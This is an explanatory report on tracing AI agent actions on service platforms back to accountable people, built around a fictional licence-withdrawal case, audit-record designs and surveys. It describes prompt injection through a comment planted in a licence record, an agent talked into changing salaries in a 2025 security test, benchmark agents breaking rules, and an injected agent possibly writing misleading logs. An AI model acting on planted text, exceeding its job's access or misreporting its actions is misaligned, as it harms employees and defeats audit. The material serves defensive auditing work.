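To discourage empty purposes, the field should accept only a link to a record that has an approver, an end date and an open state. "Operational efficiency" would fail because nobody approved it and it never ends. Somebody could still create a project called "IT improvements", renew it every year and link everything to it. Priya could spot this by counting the kinds of task under each project, since a project that covers licence withdrawals, new laptops and password resets is too broad to justify any of them.

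End dates matter because people rarely review an agent's permissions unprompted. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Mukhija and Gupta cite, 47% of non-human identities had gone unchanged for more than a year. If the agent's permission expires with the project, someone has to decide whether to renew it.

A task can fail to serve the project it is linked to, even if that project is specific, open and properly approved. If the supplier charges a flat price for Lena's program, withdrawing her licence saves nothing, even though the task's link to the project is correct. Priya could find such tasks by reading a small sample each month and asking whether each one saved money. A check on the workflow's state might also catch them if it has access to the supplier's prices.

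None of these checks can show that the approver thought about the purpose. *The Mission Model*, another post on the Mission design, concedes that hashes of an approval don't prove that a person understood it. The finance director may have approved the savings project along with forty others in one afternoon, without asking which programs staff would lose.

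## Tracing a task back through every step

Even if Lena's task names Priya as its owner and links to the savings project, Lena can't see how a decision in January led to a December task about her licence. The "Created by" field doesn't help much, because the platform writes it once and it holds only the username of the account that made the final request.

Before that request, Priya switched on a trigger, the trigger fired, the agent read ten licence records, and the model classified Lena's as no longer needed. Afterwards, an assignment rule sent the task to a support team, and a technician may have acted on it. Extra fields such as "Triggered by" would record some of these steps, but the number of steps varies from task to task, and some may happen in other systems.

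### What a trace needs

A trace is a set of linked records, one for each step. Besides its own number and time, each record needs:

- an identifier shared by every record in the same piece of work
- a pointer to the event that led to this one, often called its parent
- the actor that carried out the step
- the principal for whom the actor was working
- the authority in force at that moment

The first two items connect the records. All ten withdrawal tasks from one night would have the same trace identifier, which shows that they came from the same run but not which licence record led to which task. The pointers show that. If p(r) is the event that record r points to, an investigator reads the history of r backwards:

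r, p(r), p(p(r)), …

The search ends at a record with no parent, which should describe a person's decision or an event outside the company. Timestamps are a poor substitute for links between records, because many scheduled jobs run at 02:00 and two changes made a second apart may be unrelated.

A delegation token can hold two identities, the actor and the principal. The system has to record the agent's authority at the time of the action because permissions change. If Tomas removes the agent's task creator role on Thursday, someone who checks the settings on Friday might conclude that the agent could never have opened Wednesday's task.

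### Changes that set off other changes

In a system like ServiceNow, a single change can cause many others that nobody directly asked for. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents cope with this in a ServiceNow developer instance, a free copy of the platform for experiments. The instance had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active conventional (non-agentic) workflows. The agents had 108 tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records.

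In one example from the research, an agent assigns a new device to an employee. The employee now has more than three devices, so a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which takes away every device that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives a message that its assignment succeeded, but none about the lowered clearance or the lost devices.

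The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50, the agent had to complete a job, 13 steps long on average, without breaking a stated rule. In another 50, the model had to identify which rule a series of actions had broken and which action broke it. In half of the remaining 134, the model had to predict the database changes that an action would cause, and in the other half it had to work out the action from the changes.

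For the 50 long jobs, the researchers compared two conditions. In one, the agent saw only the replies from its tools. In the other, it also saw a log of every database change that followed each action.

| Model | Job done, tool replies only | Job done with no rule broken, tool replies only | Job done, with change log | Job done with no rule broken, with change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
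| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With tool replies only, GPT-5.1 finished 11 of the 50 jobs but broke a rule in ten of those. The change log helped every model, most of all Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from finishing two jobs without breaking a rule to finishing 15. The log also doubled that model's cost, from $1.79 to $3.60 per job.

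These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Experts designed the tasks to set off hidden workflows, so the percentages don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The chains of changes, however, come from the platform and its rules, so they would still happen with a better model, even if it foresaw more of them.

The prediction tasks bear most directly on attribution. When the models saw a set of changes and had to identify the action behind it, they were right less than 30% of the time. Part of the difficulty was that they often confused a readable name with the database's internal ID. An experienced administrator would probably do better, but would still lack information. Each entry in the change log that Gupta and colleagues used gives a table, a column, the old value and the new value, with no field for who made the change or what caused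 it.

In a sample log from the paper, one update operation produced 88 entries in four tables. It affected the incident itself, the records that time a team's response, and the records that collect statistics.

Lena could have the same problem. The technician completes the withdrawal task, and a business rule marks her licence as free. A workflow that matches the design group's membership to its licences then removes her from the group, and she can no longer open the shared drawings. The licence agent caused this in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without the agent's task, but the agent never changed the group's records. A search for everything its account changed would find the withdrawal task but not her removal from the group.

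A pointer on each automatic change would solve this. The group's record would point to the change in Lena's licence, which would point to the completed task, which would lead back to the agent. The platform would have to add these pointers, since no company is likely to edit 4,000 rules by hand. The trace would also show that somebody's group workflow contributed to the result, so people wouldn't blame the licence agent for the whole problem.

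### Four kinds of audit record

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common format for such traces. Mirja Kühlewind works at the telecommunications company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft dated 7 September 2026, and it has four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Who writes it |
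|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, instructions, approvals and refusals | The system the user deals with |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, such as creating a task | The agent, or the system where the action takes effect |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another, with its scope and limits | The agent that passes it on |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as a grant, a revocation or an expiry | Not fixed |

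The draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In its overview, the agent writes it and services write separate records of their own. But its definition places the record at the boundary where the action took effect, which would be the service. For Lena's task, the service platform is the better source, because it has direct evidence of whether it created the task and under which account. Ideally both the agent and the platform would write a record, so an auditor could compare them.

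All four types share a trace identifier. It travels with each request, either inside the access token or in the headers of the web request, so no central component has to work out afterwards which records belong together. An action record for Lena's task, adapted from the draft's sample, might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-14",
  "trace_id": "run-2026-12-02",
  "parent_id": "act-13",
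  "timestamp": "2026-12-02T02:04:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "licence-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "organisation", "id": "company" },
  "action": {
    "target": "service-platform",
    "operation": "create_task",
    "record": "TASK0041207"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["priya", "licence-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["task.create"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
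  }
}
```

The record line is an addition to the draft's sample, which gives the operation but not the item it produced. Without the task's number, nobody could tell which of the ten tasks this record describes.

The `on_behalf_of` line contains the company's name, because nobody requested the nightly run and the draft allows an organisation to be the user. Priya appears only in the delegation chain, as the person whose authority the agent was using, so that readers don't think she asked for the task that night. In the draft's sample, the user is also the first person in the chain, so software built for that case would need testing with a record like this one.

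The authorization transition record, the least familiar of the four, lists an agent's permissions before and after a change, what triggered it and who was responsible. In the draft's example, a user's approval expands an agent's permissions from reading a calendar to writing in it. By reading these records in order, an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. This matters most for agents that work for days or weeks, because their permissions may change several times.

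### Keeping the log away from the agent

In the draft, an auditing service collects the records, converts them to a common form and signs them with its own key. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep this service separate from the agent because a log that an agent writes about itself is useful for monitoring but doesn't give outsiders non-repudiation. Non-repudiation means that nobody can later credibly deny that a record existed or change its contents.

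An agent's own log can help Tomas find a fault, but it is weak evidence in a dispute about the agent. If a planted instruction led the agent to choose Lena's licence, the same instruction could have led it to write a misleading account of why. Tomas might also be able to edit the log, and he has a stake in what it shows.

The draft offers two further protections, which a company can use together or separately. Attestation provides evidence of which software and configuration were running when a system wrote the record. It could show that the licence agent was running the version Tomas had released. A transparency log is a list that lets an operator add entries but lets nobody remove them. It issues a signed receipt for each record. If someone changed act-14 a month later, the altered version would not match the receipt.

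A record can still be false with both protections in place. An agent that nobody has tampered with can misread a date, and a transparency log will preserve the mistake.

The draft also allows a simpler arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. This needs no separate service, but whoever operates an agent also operates its store. The arrangement works best when the other agent belongs to somebody else, such as an outside supplier, whose copy would be a useful check on the company's version. Two of Tomas's agents exchanging copies would add very little.

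### The status of the draft

The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF so far. It expires on 11 March 2027, and its field names are placeholders.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a "birds of a feather" session, an open meeting to find out whether enough people agree on the problem and want to work on it. Such a session is the usual first step toward an IETF working group, which is the goal here. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

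A session took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions it among the meetings there that dealt with identifying agents. The agenda allotted 90 minutes and included an architecture overview by Kühlewind and three use cases: individual users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the group's scope and charter. The session's rules excluded presentations of draft solutions.

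It isn't clear whether the session will lead to a working group. Getting a place on the programme after the July refusal suggests interest but doesn't commit the IETF to anything. Even if a group forms soon, it would first have to agree on the record formats, so companies can't yet buy a product that meets a finished standard. They can still ask suppliers for the five items that every trace needs, whatever the suppliers call them.

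### From Lena's task back to Priya's trigger

On Thursday 3 December, Lena finds that her program has gone and asks the service desk why. If the company kept records like those in the draft, somebody there could work backwards as follows:

1. **The task.** TASK0041207 shows the licence agent's username under "Created by". A custom field holds the event number act-14.
2. **act-14, an action record.** The platform created the task at 02:04 on Wednesday. The parent is act-13.
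3. **act-13, an action record.** The agent read Lena's licence record, which gave 24 August as the date of last use. The parent is int-01.
4. **int-01, an interaction record.** The daily trigger fired at 02:00 and gave the agent its objective. The record points to auth-01.
5. **auth-01, an authorization transition record.** In January the agent's permissions changed from none to creating withdrawal tasks. The parent is del-01.
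6. **del-01, a delegation record.** Priya gave the licence agent that permission until 31 December.

The service desk now knows whom to ask and which fact to check. The licence had been idle for 100 days, from 24 August to 2 December, so the agent applied its 90-day rule correctly if the August date was right. If Lena used the program last week, the fault lies in whatever records its use.

Two steps in this chain require adapting the draft somewhat. An interaction record is mainly for conversations, and there was none at 02:00, but the draft's plans for that record also mention "system events", which could include a trigger firing. The step from int-01 to auth-01 is harder to fit because it links Wednesday's run to a grant made eleven months earlier, whereas every pointer in the draft's samples stays within one trace. For standing authority, the first record of each run therefore has to cite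 the original grant, and the company has to keep the grant for at least as long as the agent uses it.

Losing any of these records damages the explanation in its own way:

| Missing record | What becomes unclear |
|---|---|
| Event number on the task | Which record belongs to Lena's task, since the agent opened ten within minutes |
| act-14 (task created) | What authority the platform accepted |
| act-13 (licence read) | Whether the agent misread the date or the date was wrong |
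| int-01 (trigger fired) | Whether a schedule, a chat or an email started the run |
| auth-01 (permission changed) | Whether the permission was still in force that night |
| del-01 (authority delegated) | Whether Priya really gave the permission that act-14 traces to her |

The trace identifier makes some gaps less serious. If act-13 disappeared, an investigator could still search for everything labelled run-2026-12-02 and find the trigger. That wouldn't work for the two January records, which belong to a different trace.

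Long chains are also fragile. If the company preserved each of the five links between the six steps 95% of the time, and losses were independent, the whole chain would survive in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). In practice, links tend to be lost together, for example when an administrator deletes every record older than six months. That would delete the record of the January grant, which all the agent's tasks depend on. The records of each nightly run would still list Priya in the delegation chain, but the trace would no longer contain proof that she gave permission.

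Even a complete chain doesn't show how the model reached its decision. Records act-13 and act-14 show only what the agent read beforehand and what it did afterward. Anyone can check the decision against a 90-day rule. With a looser instruction, the chain would show that the model received a date in August, but not how much that date affected the decision. The draft allows records to include a model's written reasoning if the model exposes it. Like the justification in the task's description, that text may help Tomas find a fault, but it doesn't prove what caused the decision.

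### What ServiceNow's logs keep

ServiceNow's execution logs seem to cover the middle of this chain better than its two ends. If the two tables a customer described in 2025 work as they seemed to, an administrator can go from a run to its steps. This corresponds roughly to the links between int-01, act-13 and act-14.

The link from the task to the run is weaker. None of the standard task fields is meant for a run number, so the service desk might have to match Lena's task to a run by account and time. Field histories can't reliably provide the link either, because one customer found untraceable IDs in them. Tomas could solve this by having his task-creating tool copy the run's identifier into a custom field. Ordinary software should do the copying, as with the project's number.

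At the other end, the trigger is itself a record, so its "Created by" field should show Priya's username. But "Created by" never changes, so if another administrator later rewrote the trigger's conditions, Priya's name would stay on a rule she no longer recognised. The company would need the history of the trigger's fields to see who changed what. It would also need to keep the trigger after switching it off, because deleting it could remove the easiest way to trace the task to her.

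The user named in the log may not identify the accountable person either. In some versions, a script on the trigger could set that user to anyone, and the AI usage log has had blank user fields.

The least certain item is what authority the agent had that night. ServiceNow works out an agent's roles at the start of each run, but it is unclear whether the logs keep them. An administrator who checks the approved list on Thursday sees the current list, which may have changed since the run. Until ServiceNow or a test settles this, Tomas should have the tool save the roles in effect along with the run's identifier.

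A company can test its logs by having someone who has never worked on the licence agent pick a task from last month and try to trace it to Priya using only stored records. Each time that person has to ask Tomas, a link is missing from the records. The test is worth repeating for a change that the agent caused indirectly, such as Lena's removal from the design group, because the trail is most likely to end early there.

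### Services that don't record, and operators who collude

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve. A hostile service may refuse to record what happened at its boundary. The operators of all the roles may collude. And a complete log doesn't ensure that the model behind the agent pursues the goals people intended.

If a service keeps no records, nobody can fully trace a task through the step where the action took effect. Suppose the licence agent asks an outside supplier that keeps no records to cancel Lena's subscription. The agent's log would show that the agent sent a request, but nobody could tell from the records whether the supplier received that request, received a different one, or cancelled the subscription for its own reasons.

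Services can also fall outside the chain without any bad intent. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating login credentials, raised this in reply to the proposed charter in May. Many shopping sites have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. Others use API keys or their own login schemes. The draft's trace can travel inside an OAuth token, which these sites don't use, or in web headers, which help only if the site reads them. Sweeney asked for a receipt that would tie the delegation to the action, however the service checks logins.

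Collusion is easiest inside a single company. Priya's employer operates the agent, the service platform's settings and probably the audit store as well. If Tomas administers all three, he can remove an embarrassing record alone. Giving the audit store to a different team would make this harder, and so would registering important records with an outside transparency log. However, the log protects a record only after it is registered. If Tomas could falsify the record before then, the receipt would confirm only that the false version existed.

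For this reason, the draft treats the audit store as only partly trustworthy and looks for agreement between records from different parties. To guard against a compromised transparency log, it suggests registering with several logs and checking that they agree. That would be excessive for software licences, but it is easier to justify for payments, where a single altered record could hide a theft.

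Tracing also works only after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave real-time enforcement out of scope, so Lena could use their records to find out why her program disappeared, but the records could not have prevented it.

### The privacy cost

The same details that make a trace useful to an investigator also make it useful to someone who wants to watch people. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, is particularly concerned about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. Web tracking already does this to some extent, but an agent's records could reveal more because they may include the person's goals, the limits they set and the decisions they were willing to hand over.

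Flanagan gives the example of a traveller booking a flight. A list of visited websites shows that someone looked at airlines, while the instruction to an agent might reveal the traveller's medical condition, budget and plans to attend a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No single company involved in the booking needs all of that information.

Flanagan also questions whether every service needs to know who is behind an agent. A service can establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it. Whether the service needs the person's identity also depends on the purpose. Deciding who is liable for a mistake may require it, but offering agents a more efficient way to look up prices does not.

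The draft's authors recognise the danger and suggest several ways to reduce it:

- **Hashed content.** The shared log holds only a hash of a conversation or a tool's output, and the company keeps the text under its own controls. An auditor with access to the text can check that it matches.
- **Separate identifiers.** Each service sees a different identifier for the same person or agent, so two services can't match their records by comparing them.
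- **Encrypted identifiers.** Only a chosen auditor can read the trace identifier.
- **A substitute at the company's boundary.** An opaque code replaces the list of people and agents when a request leaves the company, and only the company can translate it back.

These measures protect content better than they protect patterns of activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even registering a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. A trace that continues across services also shows roughly how large a piece of work is and how its steps fit together. If the content is short and predictable, hashing may not hide it either. Someone who suspects that a record contains "Lena, last used 24 August" can hash that phrase and see whether the result matches. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing prevents this.

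These protections also conflict with the purpose of the trace. If the supplier sees only an opaque code, it can't link its records to Priya without the company's help. That is usually desirable, but in a dispute the supplier would depend on its opponent to identify her. If the company lost the key or refused to hand it over, the trace would stop at the boundary between the company and the supplier. For high-value transactions, an independent auditor should therefore hold a copy of the key.

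Inside Priya's company, colleagues pose a greater risk than outside services. To review licences, the agent reads when each employee last opened each program, so a permanent trace of what it read would be a record of people's working habits. A manager could use it to guess who had been ill or was losing interest in the job. The company should apply the same limits to the trace as to the licence data, including any ban on using it for staff appraisals.

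In answering Lena's request, the service desk can limit disclosure by following the pointers from her task, which would show her only the six steps that concern her. Searching by the trace identifier would also show her the records of nine colleagues' licences. Those nine other readings can stay in the store, perhaps for a few months unless a legal duty requires longer. Priya's January grant has to stay for as long as anyone might ask about a task that depended on it.

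## When the record names the wrong person or no one

The service desk could trace Lena's task to Priya because every record along the way held the right name. In other cases, a name may be missing, it may belong to someone uninvolved in the task, or an attacker may have forged it. The right account can also appear on a task that the agent opened because of someone else's words.

Any of these could happen to the licence task:

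| Failure | "Created by" shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No person named | system | Priya asked for the task in a chat, and the platform lost her name |
| Wrong person, by accident | Jonas | Jonas ran an unrelated job, and his name ended up on the task |
| Forged name | Priya | An outsider acted through Priya's account |
| Right account, someone else's words | The licence agent | A comment in Lena's licence record told the agent to withdraw it |

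### Tasks opened by "system"

In January 2026 a ServiceNow customer reported in a forum post, *Opened by returning "deleted or no display value"* (2026), that some catalogue tasks were appearing under "system" instead of the user who had submitted the request. The problem had begun about a month earlier. The customer had ruled out an incorrect run-as setting, because the flows were set to run as the user who starts the session. Tasks from the older type of automation, which most of the customer's catalogue still used, had the same fault. When another forum member asked whether scripts were creating the tasks, the customer replied that they came from ordinary catalogue requests. The thread ends with the cause still unknown.

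Since two types of automation went wrong at about the same time, the fault was probably in something they share and not in the settings of one flow. An investigator should next check the request that the catalogue task belongs to, because its own "Opened by" and "Requested for" fields may still contain the submitter's name.

No one requests the nightly licence run, so if it ran as a dynamic user, "system" would probably be the correct value. The same word can therefore mean either that the platform lost the requester's name or that there was no requester. An investigator can tell which by checking whether the run started from a chat or catalogue request, which a person makes, or from a schedule, which has only the people who set it up.

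### The engineer who denied creating a task

ServiceNow can scan a company's network and keep a register of the equipment it finds. If two entries look like the same machine, it can open a task to remove the duplicate. In *Remediate duplicate tasks*, gwadsworth9 (2024) wrote that their company's tasks of this kind had always appeared under mid.user, the account the scanning software uses. Then several Windows servers turned up with the same serial number, and the new task listed an infrastructure engineer under "Created by", though he said he hadn't created it.

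gwadsworth9 read through scripts that handle duplicates and found nothing that decided whose name went on the task. The engineer's name didn't appear in the servers' records either. A forum member suggested that the platform can chain records together, so that if someone runs an import and the import sets off another script, that person's name ends up on whatever the script creates. But a network scan had found these servers, not an import. The same member then wondered whether the engineer had started a scan by hand, and otherwise called it a mystery. Another suggested checking for scheduled jobs that ran under his account. Nobody confirmed any of this.

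If the engineer did start a scan by hand, he and the record could both be right, because his account would have set off the process without his knowing that it would open a task. If he didn't, the platform credited the wrong person. The "Created by" field would look the same in both cases.

A plausible wrong name can do more harm than "system", because people stop looking once they have a name. gwadsworth9 noticed that the first work note on the task also appeared under the engineer's name. The team removing the duplicates could easily have taken the note as confirmation, although the name on it probably came from the same source as the one in the "Created by" field.

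Neither forum post mentions an AI agent, but agents create records on the same platform and can set off the same chains of automatic changes. The design group's history, for example, could show the technician's name beside Lena's removal even though the technician never touched the group.

### A forged name

A flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform (CVE-2025-12420; MITRE, 2026) let an outsider act as another user until the company patched its hosted instances in October 2025. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

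Forgery is hard to spot from inside the platform. If an outsider acts through Priya's account, the software records her name on everything that follows, just as if she had done it herself. "Created by", the work notes and the execution log could all agree because they take the identity from the same session, so an investigator should count them as one piece of evidence.

Better evidence comes from a system the outsider didn't control. The company's login service may have no record of Priya signing in that morning, or the connection may have come from a country she has never visited. A separate audit store helps if it recorded how the user logged in, but not if it only copied the username from the platform.

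Patching a flaw doesn't correct the names already in the database. The patch date varies because ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the update themselves. Someone investigating a task from late 2025 should find out when their instance received the patch. A task created before that date isn't suspect for that reason alone, but Priya's denial would deserve more weight.

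### The right account and someone else's words

An attacker who can get an agent to act for them does not need to forge a name. The notes agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in a meeting document was a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. The company that operated the compiler kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user did not have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

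The compiler had the company's permission to save statistics and the user's instruction to save output, but no way to keep the two apart when it opened a file. Hardy's solution was to have users pass permission to write to the file along with its name, so the compiler could save their output only where they could save it themselves. GitLab gets a similar effect by limiting an agent to the access it shares with the person who started it.

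Anyone who looked up which program had overwritten the bills would have correctly identified the compiler, but would not have learned who typed the file name.

With a language model, the attacker doesn't need a particular field to fill in, because any text the model reads can influence what it does. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, told Analytics India Magazine that the company's staff had talked an agent built for routine personnel requests into changing employees' salaries during an internal security test in 2025. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relates the interview. The agent wasn't supposed to change pay, but it had access to a function that could, and nothing stopped the agent from using it.

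Cross attributes this to the agent's permissions rather than the model, and recommends giving each agent only the access its job needs. That would have prevented the salary changes, because an agent that answers questions about holidays doesn't need write access to pay records. It wouldn't prevent such changes by an agent whose job is to enter approved pay rises, because that agent does need write access. The platform would have to check whether the person behind each request is allowed to change salaries, or a human would have to approve each change first. Casey recommends human approval for high-stakes actions.

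Cross doesn't report which identity the agent ran under. If the agent had its own account, the salary history would correctly show that account, and only the conversation would show who had persuaded the agent to make the change.

The licence agent has no conversation at night, so any words that misled it would have to come from a record. Suppose Jonas wants Lena's licence for a colleague. He comments on her licence record that she has left the company and that the licence must go back today. The agent then opens a withdrawal task. "Created by" and the trace are both correct, showing the licence agent and Priya's trigger respectively, but Jonas's name appears only in the history of the licence record. To find him, the service desk would need to read everything the agent read about Lena's licence, as it stood at 02:00, and check who wrote each part.

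Finding Jonas's comment wouldn't prove that it led the agent to propose withdrawing the licence. Tomas could test this by running the agent 20 times on a copy of the record with the comment and 20 times without it. If the agent proposed withdrawal 19 times with the comment and once without, the comment almost certainly mattered. If it proposed withdrawal all 40 times, perhaps because the licence had been idle for 100 days, the comment was improper but didn't affect the result. The test needs the same model and instructions the agent used that night, so the company has to keep a note of both.

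### How common missing links are

Most of the available figures come from surveys of managers about their companies' controls, not from counts of wrong or missing names in task records. The companies that fund these surveys usually sell a solution to the problem.

ServiceNow, which sells software for governing agents, polled cybersecurity leaders for a study it released in autumn 2026. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) reproduces a graphic in which 20% of companies have an accountable person for AI agents. That wording could mean one person in charge of all a company's agents, or a named owner for each one. A company that divides ownership of its agents among twelve department heads would fit only the second meaning. The figure suggests that clear ownership is uncommon, but it doesn't show that 80% of agents have no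 owner.

A company also can't name an owner for an agent it doesn't know about. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises in its survey had unknown AI agents. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January, and the security company Token Security commissioned the survey. Respondents can't report an agent that nobody has found, so their answers must reflect agents found late or a suspicion that more exist.

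This result is hard to reconcile with ServiceNow's study, in which 59% of security teams in Germany said they had a complete and current register of the agents in live use. If 82% of companies have unknown agents, at most 18% can have a complete register. The surveys had different respondents and ran in different months, which may explain part of the gap. Some teams probably also believe their register is complete because they haven't yet found the missing agents.

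Other surveys asked whether companies can tell what an agent did. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a June research note by the Cloud Security Alliance with these figures:

- 68% of organisations can't reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs
- 43% use shared service accounts for agents
- 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity

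A reader of the record can't tell which agent acted when several share an account, or whether an agent acted at all when agents use a person's identity. The note combines several vendor-sponsored surveys with different methods and, by its own description, is AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The 68% is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies have the problem, though it is still a reason for a company to check its own logs.

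Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February. Stojan reports that only 26% were "very confident" they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. The other 74% include anyone who was fairly confident, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies would fail to prove it.

Stojan also writes that in 97.7% of the AI agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate, the agent offered no verified information about its own identity or the party it was acting for. Arkose's figure doesn't depend on what managers believe, but the company's own software decided which sessions were legitimate, and the figure covers agents visiting customer-facing websites, not agents opening internal tasks. It is still relevant if the licence agent contacts an outside supplier, because the supplier would usually have no verified way to identify Priya's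 company, let alone Priya.

The MIT AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, has an *AI Agents* entry for ServiceNow. Its researchers found no public documentation that ServiceNow's agents identify themselves as AI to the people they deal with, though a customer could still configure an agent to do so. In web requests, the platform sends the label "ServiceNow/1.0", which every ServiceNow instance uses, so a website can't tell an agent's request from one by an ordinary script.

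For steered agents, the closest measure is the number of attempts, not successes. The security company Check Point, also cited by Stojan, detected about five times as many of the longer prompt-injection texts in May 2026 as in March. By May, these texts made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Its customers' traffic may not resemble a service desk's.

### What self-reports can show

A survey answer shows what a manager believes about a company's agents. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. According to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps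 Widen*, 23% reported full visibility of their agents, and Rubrik's researchers thought even that was probably too high.

Respondents are therefore somewhat inclined to overrate their own controls, while sponsors have a reason to ask questions that produce alarming answers. These biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows their size, so we can't assume they cancel out.

How a survey defines a term like "incident" can matter as much as whom it samples. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year*, reports that 88% of UK firms and 92% of German firms in ServiceNow's study had had an agent-related security incident in the past year. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, the figure was 65%. Incidents may have become more common between the two surveys, but a broader definition could also explain the difference.

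The surveys agree on the direction, and they are good enough evidence that many security managers doubt they could trace an agent's action to a person. They don't measure how many tasks at Priya's company name the wrong person.

She could measure that directly by having an auditor draw 100 agent-created tasks at random and check each name against evidence from outside the platform, such as login records and the agent's configuration. If none of the names is wrong, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, by the "rule of three" (when n checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). The licence agent opens about 300 tasks a month, so up to nine names a month could still be wrong after a clean audit. The audit would catch missing and mistaken names better than forged ones, and it would find a steered agent only if the auditor also read what the agent had read.

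### What an investigator can infer from a name

Suppose "Created by" on Lena's task shows Priya's username. Without further evidence, the service desk can infer that the platform probably processed the request under Priya's account. Anything more about Priya needs evidence of a different kind:

| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Priya was using her account | A login from her device at that time, recorded outside the platform |
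| Priya started the agent | Her message in the chat, or a run record that shows no schedule or other automation |
| Priya wanted Lena's licence withdrawn | Her approval of that particular withdrawal |
| Nobody else steered the agent | The text the agent read, with the author of each part |
| Priya was accountable that night | The owner recorded for the agent at the time of the run |

The date in the last row matters because, as ServiceNow writes, the person accountable for an agent can change from one task to the next.

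A disputed name is more likely to be wrong than the overall error rate suggests, because people rarely dispute a correct one. Suppose one task in 1,000 has the wrong name, and the person named always objects. Suppose people also object to one in 200 correct names, because they have forgotten the task or want to avoid trouble. Then 1,000 tasks would produce one justified objection and about five unjustified ones, so a disputed name would have about a one in six chance of being wrong, compared with one in 1,000 for tasks in general. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever people dispute wrong names more often than correct ones. The service desk should therefore check a disputed name before acting on it, even if the logs are usually reliable.

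If the field shows "system" or is blank, the service desk can't conclude that nobody wanted the task or that nobody is accountable for it. It should put the withdrawal on hold, so that Lena keeps her program, and ask Priya, who owns the licence process, whether the task should exist. Priya can answer that even if nobody finds out why the name is missing.

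## What makes a named person accountable

Attribution means establishing which person, agent and authority was behind an action. Accountability is the duty to explain the action, correct it and bear its consequences. A company can have either one without the other. For example, Priya can decide whether Lena's task should exist even if nobody finds out what caused it.

A complete trace might show that the agent misread a date in Lena's record. The company would then have attributed the task, but Lena would get her program back only if somebody had a duty to restore it. Even if the logs are lost and nobody knows why the task exists, Priya can still apologise, return the licence and stop the agent while Tomas looks for the fault.

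Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Priya's name on a task identifies an actor but doesn't create a forum. Lena can ask Priya questions, but she also needs a manager or a complaints process that can overrule Priya. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, warns that accountability may be only rhetorical if nobody investigates failures or puts them right.

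### The case for a named human

"Every agent action must trace back to a real human," writes Kolhe (2026), in *The Attribution Gap*. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such identities. The argument behind this view has three premises:

- Someone must answer when an agent's action does harm.
- Only people and organisations can answer.
- A named individual answers better than a department.

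Whether someone must answer depends on what answering means. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. So if answering means taking the blame, the premise that someone must answer is false. The premise is much more plausible if answering means explaining what happened and putting it right, which Lena needs even if nobody did anything wrong.

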